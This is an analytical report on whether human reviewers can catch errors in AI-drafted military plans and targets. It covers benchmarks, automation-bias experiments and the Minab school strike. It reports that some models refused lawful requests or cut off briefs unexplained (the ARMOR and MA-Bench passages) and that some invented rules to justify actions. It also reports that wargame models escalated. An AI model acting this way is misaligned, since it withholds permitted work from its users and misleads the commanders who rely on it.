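An unsuitable plan passes numerical checks, such as whether there is enough fuel. The infrared weapon in DASH-2 may have been available, in range and powerful enough, but cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor. The reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather will be at the time. The plan may look fine to someone without that knowledge, so this kind of error is harder to catch than a shortage of fuel.

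Other plans are wrong because they rest on false or old data. The reasoning and the choice of weapon may be faultless, but a unit has moved or a building has changed its use. The reviewer can't discover this by rereading the draft and has to check the source and its date. In DASH-2, the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, which one battle manager took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. The most serious reported case of old data is the strike at Minab in the Iran war, which a later section examines.

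The last kind of error is a plan that is sound on paper but contrary to the commander's purpose, as with the flooded town in the earlier river example. There is no clear case in the reports of these trials. The nearest comes from a War College exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The software, Donovan, first recommended a far more aggressive response than the policy they eventually chose. That could mean that its recommendation didn't fit their aims, or only that they preferred a more cautious way of achieving them. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only if they know why the commander gave the order.

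One bad plan can contain several of these errors. The public results also don't include the share of each kind, so nobody can yet calculate how much of their time reviewers should spend on each.

### Language models as planners

The Air Force hasn't described how the several companies' tools in the DASH results work, but researchers have tested language models more openly. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) presented an early planner from the Army Research Laboratory that combined a language model with extracts from military doctrine. It drafted plans within seconds and revised them when a commander commented. Goecks tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, against a human expert and programs that had learned by trial and error. A game gives a clear result, but *WARBENCH* (2026) warns against scoring plans only by enemy casualties or ground gained. Such scores can reward attrition,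 as the Vietnam body count did, while ignoring legal limits.

Later researchers have built both planners and tests. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for automating the whole job. The most detailed test is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), three of whose four authors work at Scale AI, a company that sells such software. It examines mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out the problem before drafting a COA. The researchers gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them unconfirmed or contradictory. Military planners had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs.

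The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Because some mistakes matter more than others, the researchers also calculated a weighted score:

$$S = \frac{\text{points for requirements met} - \text{points for wrong moves}}{\text{points available for requirements}}$$

Meeting a critical requirement earns 9 points and meeting a minor one earns 2, while a critically harmful move deducts 9. A brief that earned 65 of 100 available points but made one such move would score 0.56, close to Muse Spark's 0.574. On average, the models made three to five of the listed wrong moves per brief, about two of them critical. One wrong move is treating a judgement that intelligence officers hold with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked only fifth on coverage.

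The models did best on requirements that depended on a fact stated outright in one document, meeting 58 percent of them. They met 33 percent of those that called for an inference, which is the part of planning where a model is most likely to miss the commander's purpose. In one scenario, American forces had to protect Cuban civilians while a plan for regime change awaited a separate decision. A good brief had to keep the two apart so that the rescue wouldn't look like an invasion. The researchers counted this as an inference, although one of the scenario's background documents explicitly warned about it.

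Omissions accounted for 60 percent of the unmet requirements, and incorrect or unsupported statements for less than 2 percent. The classification relied on keywords and left 28 percent unassigned. Reading the draft for mistakes is therefore a poor way to find most of the failures, because they leave nothing on the page to mark. The reviewer needs an independent idea of what the plan should contain. The War College students had the same trouble with an omission. They left Taiwan out of their response to China, and Donovan didn't raise it either, but the lead facilitator noticed.

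MA-Bench probably understates what a well-built planning system could do. Each model worked from a single prompt, most ran at medium effort, and the brief could not exceed 3,000 words. The researchers also didn't have human staffs write briefs for comparison, so the 62 percent can't be compared with DASH-3's 48. Another language model marked the briefs, and it agreed with the expert majority at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the experts' own agreement was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, four qualified planners scored 0.42 on yes-or-no questions about the same briefs. If DASH's judges disagreed as often, its percentages would depend a good deal on who was judging.

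*ARMOR 2025* (2026) points to the same weakness. It tested 21 models on military law and doctrine, using 519 prompts. The models were more reliable at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at judging whether harm to civilians would be proportionate. Some invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. Refusals also occurred in MA-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stopped mid-sentence in every brief on one crisis, without explanation. A reviewer would notice this at once, but the headquarters would still have no plan.

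Several wargames have put models in the place of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models played eight simulated countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five models tested tended to escalate, and the timing followed no predictable pattern. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

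These games are weak evidence about staff work because the models played heads of state, who set their own aims, while a planning tool receives its aims from a commander. Most of the models are also out of date. The results still give reviewers a reason to check whether a draft plan uses more force than the order requires, even when the plan is feasible.

### If software plans better than people, what does a check add?

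In DASH-3, the software got 97 percent of its plans right, while human planners got fewer than half of theirs right. This makes human review harder to justify, because the planners don't look like good judges of the software's plans.

The earlier comparison, which used invented values, shows how small the net benefit of review can be. Its reviewer catches half of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones. If 3 percent of drafts are bad, that reviewer prevents 1.5 points of harm per plan but adds about 1.2. If they wrongly rejected more than about 5 percent of the good drafts, the headquarters would do better without them. People who don't know the weapons could easily exceed that rate. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he would presumably have trouble judging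 a plan built on them.

Software can also do some of the checking. A second program can add up fuel and compare ranges faster than any officer, and developers can write a rule about using infrared weapons in cloud once somebody has noticed the problem. As software catches more errors, the remaining ones will be the hardest for people to see, and the case for having a person routinely check every line will get weaker.

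But the 48 percent measures how well people write plans under pressure, and checking plans is a different skill. A reviewer can check one claim at a time with the documents open, and doesn't have to invent anything. Someone who could never have devised a refuelling schedule may still notice that one aircraft is missing from it. The next section covers how often trained people catch such errors. DASH-3 could have helped answer that question by comparing the scores of people alone, software alone, and software whose drafts a person had corrected. The Air Force published only the first two, so outsiders can't tell whether the battle managers would have raised or lowered the software's 97 percent.

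The 97 percent also reflects a good deal of human work. People chose the problems, cleaned the data and supplied the weather information. In a war, reports will arrive late and in the wrong format, some will be false, and no developer will have prepared them. The headquarters won't know whether today's problem resembles the ones on which its software scored 97 percent or the ones on which another tool scored 70. At 70 percent, the reviewer in the example prevents 15 points of harm per plan instead of 1.5, while the downside of review is almost the same.

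The officers who ran the trials still want a person involved, but they describe different roles. Claude expects to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, both to confirm that plans are viable and to make the decision. Ohlund describes the computer making, sorting and ranking all the recommendations, and a person who "will then just make some final decisions". That person would see only the recommendations the software had ranked highly. Ohlund calls this human on the loop, although by the usual definition a person who must still decide is in the loop.

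The evidence so far favours having software do the arithmetic and using people where software is weakest. That means having someone ask about the weather when the plan uses the infrared weapon, and having someone work on the Cuban rescue who knows why the invasion plan must be kept in a separate folder.

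## Do trained reviewers catch errors that others miss?

Training probably helps, but trained people still miss many errors when a machine recommends the wrong answer. In the most relevant military experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. In a medical trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI did markedly worse when the AI's advice contained errors. The cadets identified aircraft in pictures and the doctors diagnosed fictional patients. Neither group checked a plan, so the results apply only partly to military headquarters.

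### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, such as approving a plan that relies on a missile battery that has moved away. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, such as overlooking a minefield that the software left off the map.

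Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than the alternative. A reviewer with this bias sends back sound plans, or rewrites them and makes them worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. A later section covers the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the usual example of automation bias.

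In the earlier cost comparison, automation bias lowers $d$, the share of bad plans that the reviewer catches, and algorithm aversion raises $f$, the share of good plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A reviewer who rejects every plan never follows bad advice but also rejects every good plan, while one who accepts every plan never rejects a good plan but catches no bad ones. A test of reviewers therefore has to count both kinds of mistake, and many studies count only one.

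### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official behind the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. On average they got just over half of these right, little better than guessing. They then saw ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds.

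The researchers randomly varied three things, making eight combinations: whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether participants read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

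Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched answers after advice from the AI. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using two quiz questions and a survey about what the person had heard about AI and which AI tools they had used. They estimated with a statistical model that people with no background switched 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject.

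The rise is better established than the fall. If $s$ is the chance of switching and $x$ the background score, the model is

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = c + 1.289\,x - 1.547\,x^2$$

where $c$ stands for everything else, such as age and the difficulty of the picture. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42. It gives 16 percent only at a score of 1, and the highest score in the paper's summary of the data is 0.86. At that score the formula gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for someone who knows nothing about AI. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample contained very few experts. The raw averages do rise and fall in the same way, however, so the hump isn't just a product of the formula.

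A switch isn't always a mistake, because the count includes people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one as well as people who did the reverse. The evidence that knowledge improves judgement comes from a smaller analysis of participants who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using the AI's advice was around 50 percent among those with little background and nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

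Less skilled participants also switched their answers on AI advice more often. Those who got every practice picture wrong later switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. This fits the common-sense view that people rely on advice when they can't judge for themselves.

For planning, the worry is that a short course could make a wary officer overconfident. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because it compared people who already knew more or less about AI and didn't train anyone. The task was also far simpler than a review. Participants had a few seconds to choose between two answers to one question, while a reviewer may have an hour, several colleagues and a hundred separate claims to check.

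### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22. The researchers measured mistakes using only the easier pictures, in which anyone could confirm the right answer from the guide provided.

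| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for skill, AI background, age and sex | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when told the adviser was fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
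| Switched when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The difference on wrong advice is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted figure don't overlap, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. Cadets also gave more weight to an adviser labelled as tested than to one labelled as untested, which the public hardly did. That habit would be useful in a reviewer if the labels were truthful, but in the experiment they were uninformative because the researchers assigned them at random.

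Kahn and colleagues conclude from the figures on correct advice that cadets were as averse to algorithms as everyone else, but those figures seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Although the researchers write that they looked only at advice that contradicted the first answer, their counts are close to the total number of times people would have received any AI advice. With 702 people doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, that total would be about 1,560, and the paper counts 1,592 rounds. For the cadets, the expected total is 524 and the count is 516. If rounds with agreeing advice were included, a person who was right from the start and sensibly changed nothing counts as having rejected correct advice, and the figures of around 45 percent reveal very little about aversion. The cadets' advantage on wrong advice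 would remain and might even grow, because they started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to abandon it.

West Point's training may not have caused the difference. All cadets receive military instruction and some teaching on AI, but nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. West Point selects its students, and 45 percent of the cadets invited chose to take the survey. The cadets were 72 percent male and all attended one American academy, while the public sample was 43 percent male and came from nine countries. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is weak because Horowitz and Kahn had found that a background in AI changes how people respond to its advice.

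The adjusted comparison accounts for some of these differences, but not for selection or nationality. It also showed no detectable link between people's AI background and their tendency to follow wrong advice. This weakens the idea that lessons on AI protected the cadets, although the model assumed a straight-line relationship and would have missed a hump like the one in the earlier experiment. Attitude may have mattered more. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

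The researchers write that they can't prove training was the cause. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) implies that it was. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A better test would give lessons on AI to a randomly chosen half of one year's intake, then test everyone before the other half took them.

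Even a proven effect might not transfer to planning. The researchers could measure only errors of commission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Omissions were the most common failure in the mission-analysis briefs that language models wrote for MA-Bench, so reviewers of plans would often have to catch a kind of mistake that the experiment did not measure. They would also rarely have a guide that quickly shows whether a plan is correct.

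### Doctors who had taken a course

Medicine offers stronger experiments, because researchers can plant errors in the advice and compare the doctors' answers with an agreed diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, comes closest to testing trained reviewers. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

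Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for their reasoning, and those given the faulty set averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the difference averaged about 28 points across the faulty ones. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

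These doctors had more training in judging AI output than many officers are likely to get, and it didn't protect them. But the trial can't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group, which might have done even worse. The comparison group also received good advice, so part of the 14-point difference comes from that help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that avoids this problem by using unaided accuracy as the baseline. In that study, wrong AI advice pushed 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided accuracy.

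Knowledge of the subject seems to help people catch AI errors more than knowledge of AI does, though the evidence is thin. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. All three experience groups rated around 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those images wrong.

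On a planning staff, the counterpart of the experienced radiologist is an officer who has scheduled tankers for years and notices at once that an aircraft can't be back in time. The review of medical education also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A plan is usually harder to verify than a single image, so planners might do worse than the radiologists. But planners may also have more time, and colleagues to ask.

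Researchers have tried some simple remedies. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. A military reviewer could list what a sound plan needs before opening the draft. Comparing the draft with that list would also help them spot omissions.

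Warnings on individual cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six invented patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three cases. A randomly chosen half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light that combined the judgements of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. A headquarters could use a similar signal to direct a reviewer to the doubtful lines of a plan. Like the referrals Nelson proposes, it could miss false data that all the models had accepted.

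Doctors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good answers. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gave 50 doctors up to six cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have distrusted good answers, and others may have asked the model poor questions. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Long experience that helps a reviewer reject a bad plan may therefore also lead them to reject a good one that doesn't look like their own work.

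### Less effort when the AI sounds sure

People also check less carefully when a machine's answer seems certain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and earned a bonus for correct answers. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could also look things up. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 80 percent of the statements marked 80 percent were true.

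Participants spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. Yet when the AI was confident, they still overruled it too often and would have scored higher by simply copying it, so the reduced effort was not a sign of automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants declared definitely false, 29 percent were true. Spending less time on the easy cases was fairly sensible and did little harm to people's own judgements.

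A second round of the experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. People who didn't see the AI's assessments got 68.9 percent of the statements right, and those who did got 72.3 percent. The AI alone would have scored about 73.3 percent. The best arrangement scored 74.9 percent by using the AI's answer when it was confident and sending the other statements to a person. The researchers also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, even the best arrangement would be only negligibly better than the AI alone.

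There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to military planning by letting software approve the plans it is sure of. The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers, and no headquarters has anything like that number of plans with known outcomes. When a language model writes "high confidence" in a draft COA, that label has not been calibrated in a comparable way. The experiment also treated all mistakes as equal, whereas wrongly approving a strike on a hospital is far worse than wrongly delaying a strike on a fuel depot. And the participants were members of the public with no special knowledge, so a specialist might add more than they did.

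Agreement between a reviewer and a machine can also be misleading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines what happens when people misjudge how far the AI's information overlaps with their own. For example, an officer might read in the morning intelligence summary that an enemy brigade is at a crossroads, then review an AI-generated plan to attack it there. If the software took the location from the same summary, the plan adds no new evidence, and the officer should be no surer of the location than before.

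### How many bad plans get past the reviewer

A reviewer's detection rate isn't enough to tell a commander how far to trust an approved plan. That also depends on how many of the drafts were bad. With $p$ for the share of drafts that are bad, and $d$ and $f$ as before, the share of approved plans that are bad is

$$b = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The top line is the bad plans that the reviewer misses. The bottom line adds the good plans that they correctly approve.

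The following figures are illustrative. Suppose software drafts 100 plans and 30 are bad, close to the proportion for one company's tool in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones stops 24 bad plans and misses 6. The reviewer also approves 63 good plans, so 6 of the 69 approved plans, or 8.7 percent, are bad. The table repeats the calculation for better software that produces only 3 bad plans in 100, first with the same reviewer and then with one who has become less attentive because of long runs of good plans.

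| Per 100 drafts | 30 bad, $d$ = 80% | 3 bad, $d$ = 80% | 3 bad, $d$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected | 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Bad plans approved | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Good plans rejected | 7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Good plans approved | 63 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Share of approved plans that are bad | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Share of rejected plans that are bad | 77% | 20% | 11% |

The fall from 80 to 40 percent is an assumption, but some evidence supports its direction. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The most experienced radiologists had a similar drop, from 82 percent correct to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong, but bad advice caused it, not the rarity of errors. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the effect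 of rare errors on military planners.

In this example, even a reviewer who caught none of the 3 bad plans and rejected 10 percent of the good ones wouldn't cancel out the benefit of better software. Of the approved plans, 3.3 percent would be bad, compared with 8.7 percent originally. That would still be slightly worse than the 3 percent with no reviewer. If a reviewer rejects a share $d$ of the bad plans and a share $f$ of the good ones, review multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, so it improves the approved plans only if $d$ is larger than $f$. The alert reviewer cuts the odds to 22 percent of what they were, and the inattentive one to 67 percent.

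The consequences of the reviewer's mistakes change too. With the weaker software, about three in four of the plans the reviewer rejected were bad, compared with about one in nine with the better software and the inattentive reviewer. A commander who has seen the reviewer hold up eight sound plans for every bad one may well overrule the reviewer when a plan is bad.

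## Why has human review failed in real operations?

In the cases that have become public, people approved errors mainly because they had little to check them against except the information that had produced them. The most serious case is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. That spring, the US military also came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, until officials went back to the evidence behind it. Software helped select the target at Minab, and a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. Both errors therefore arose early in planning, while staffs were still working out what was where, and neither case involved a complete AI-generated plan.

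### How a school became a target

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war with Iran. Outsiders can check much of the background without the Pentagon's help. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. Military Times places the school less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. According to Amnesty International's reading of satellite images, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch, and the school had its own website.

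Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the Minab prosecutor's early April count of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Other figures from UN and Iranian officials reach at least 168. Only the prosecutor's count has a full breakdown, but it comes from a government at war with the United States.

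Events inside the American headquarters are much harder to check. Nearly all the information about them comes from officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described a series of small failures.

American intelligence had classified the site as a Guard facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry after the school opened. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information to the people who choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

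In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on US Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven, still under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Drawing up such lists, including judging how each target serves the operation's aims, had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but much of that work took minutes with Maven.

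People then reviewed the target. A New Indian Express explainer, based largely on Bloomberg's reporting, lists the reviewers as intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets for attack), legal advisers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. None of the published accounts describes what each reviewer saw or how long each review took.

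No one on Central Command's civilian-harm team looked at Minab before the strike. The team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most such units. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such teams map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Pentagon didn't require their review, though it had become routine in recent years. It is unknown whether the team would have raised doubts about the school.

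The outdated classification is the best-supported part of this account. By mid-March, people briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command took its coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, and Bloomberg's sources described the same fault six months later. The satellite images also show that the site had changed. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is less well supported because it depends on how a few anonymous officials interpreted their colleagues' behaviour.

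### The Pentagon still hasn't published its inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry, which began in March. In May, he promised Congress transparency. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike.

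In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the government had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

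The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so under the House wording it could postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

In September, UN investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though their report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The UN finding covers what the reviewers should have done, but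 doesn't explain why they failed to do it, which only the American files could settle.

### Were people or software at fault?

Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that anyone has shown its software caused the strike. The company says it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. Former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", Military Times reports. They pointed out that people had compiled the old data and fed it to Maven.

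Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also blamed bad data, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. He thought the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site. In Bloomberg's later account, the school itself was on the target list, which doesn't fit his explanation very well.

Nothing published so far shows that Maven mishandled its data. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but nobody has reported that the software misread an image of the school. It apparently treated the site as a Guard facility because the record described it as one.

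A similar disaster happened in 1999, long before Maven existed. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

Even so, the software may have made people less careful. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and Bloomberg couldn't establish why. If Palantir thought the government was checking the data, and officers thought Maven was, both could have acted reasonably and the data could still have gone unchecked. Palantir has since added a check of the underlying intelligence, which a later section covers. This suggests that what the officers expected was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the older version was faulty.

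Haste also explains only part of the failure. The wall and separate entrances appear to have been finished by 2017, and the analyst made the note in 2019, so American intelligence had years of relative calm to correct the record. The rush in February removed a last chance to notice an error that was already about nine years old.

### Why five reviews were not five safeguards

A target that five kinds of specialist have approved sounds very safe. Suppose that each reviewer misses a given error 20 percent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

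$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 3 in 10,000. But if all five trust the same record, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Once the person responsible for the record has missed the error, the other four have no reason to notice it, and the chance that it gets through stays close to 20 percent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two backup pumps, for example, give little protection if both run off the same power line.

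Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. Let $m$ be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, and let $q$ be the share of errors that lie in the shared record, which the reviewers catch or miss as a group. The chance that an error gets past all five is then

$$q\,m + (1-q)\,m^5$$

With $m$ at 20 percent, the share of errors that gets past all five reviews is 2 percent if a tenth of the errors are in the shared record and 10 percent if half are. Even a modest amount of shared information therefore makes five reviews dozens of times weaker than they appear. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers catch four out of five errors in the shared record. If they can see only that record, they will catch none of them.

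The difference becomes serious when there are many targets. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have out-of-date records, and that each review catches 80 percent of such errors. Five independent reviews would let through, on average, one of these targets in about 150 campaigns of that size. If all five reviews relied on the same record and caught or missed each error together, they would let through an average of four in every campaign.

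The usual division of labour may explain how each person involved in the Minab attack could have done their own job properly. A targeteer can confirm that a Guard facility serves the aim of crippling Iran's navy, a lawyer can confirm that it is generally a lawful target, and a commander can agree that it is worth two missiles. All three answers depend on the site being a Guard facility. The imagery specialist was in the best position to question that, since the soccer pitch was visible from above. But the investigators found that outdated imagery had contributed to the attack, and a specialist who had only old pictures would have seen a building inside a military compound.

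Software can increase this dependence. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. No published account shows that a lawyer relied on such a draft at Minab. But the draft would have been based on the old classification, and if it was well written, it could have made a lawyer more confident in that classification than the evidence justified.

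The same thing can happen between organisations. An essay summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services will probably come to rely on the same underlying models. Several agencies could then agree because they had all, in effect, used the same model. This is a prediction, but it follows the same logic as the five reviews.

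Adding reviewers who rely on the same record would hardly help. In the example where half of the errors lie in the shared record, ten reviewers let through 10 percent of errors, just as five do. Adding one reviewer who uses a separate source and catches only half of what the others miss cuts this to 5 percent. At Minab, that source could have been a recent satellite photograph, the analyst's note or the school's website. A civilian-harm team would have been useful mostly because its job is to find out who lives and works around a site, which it can't do just from the military's entry for the site.

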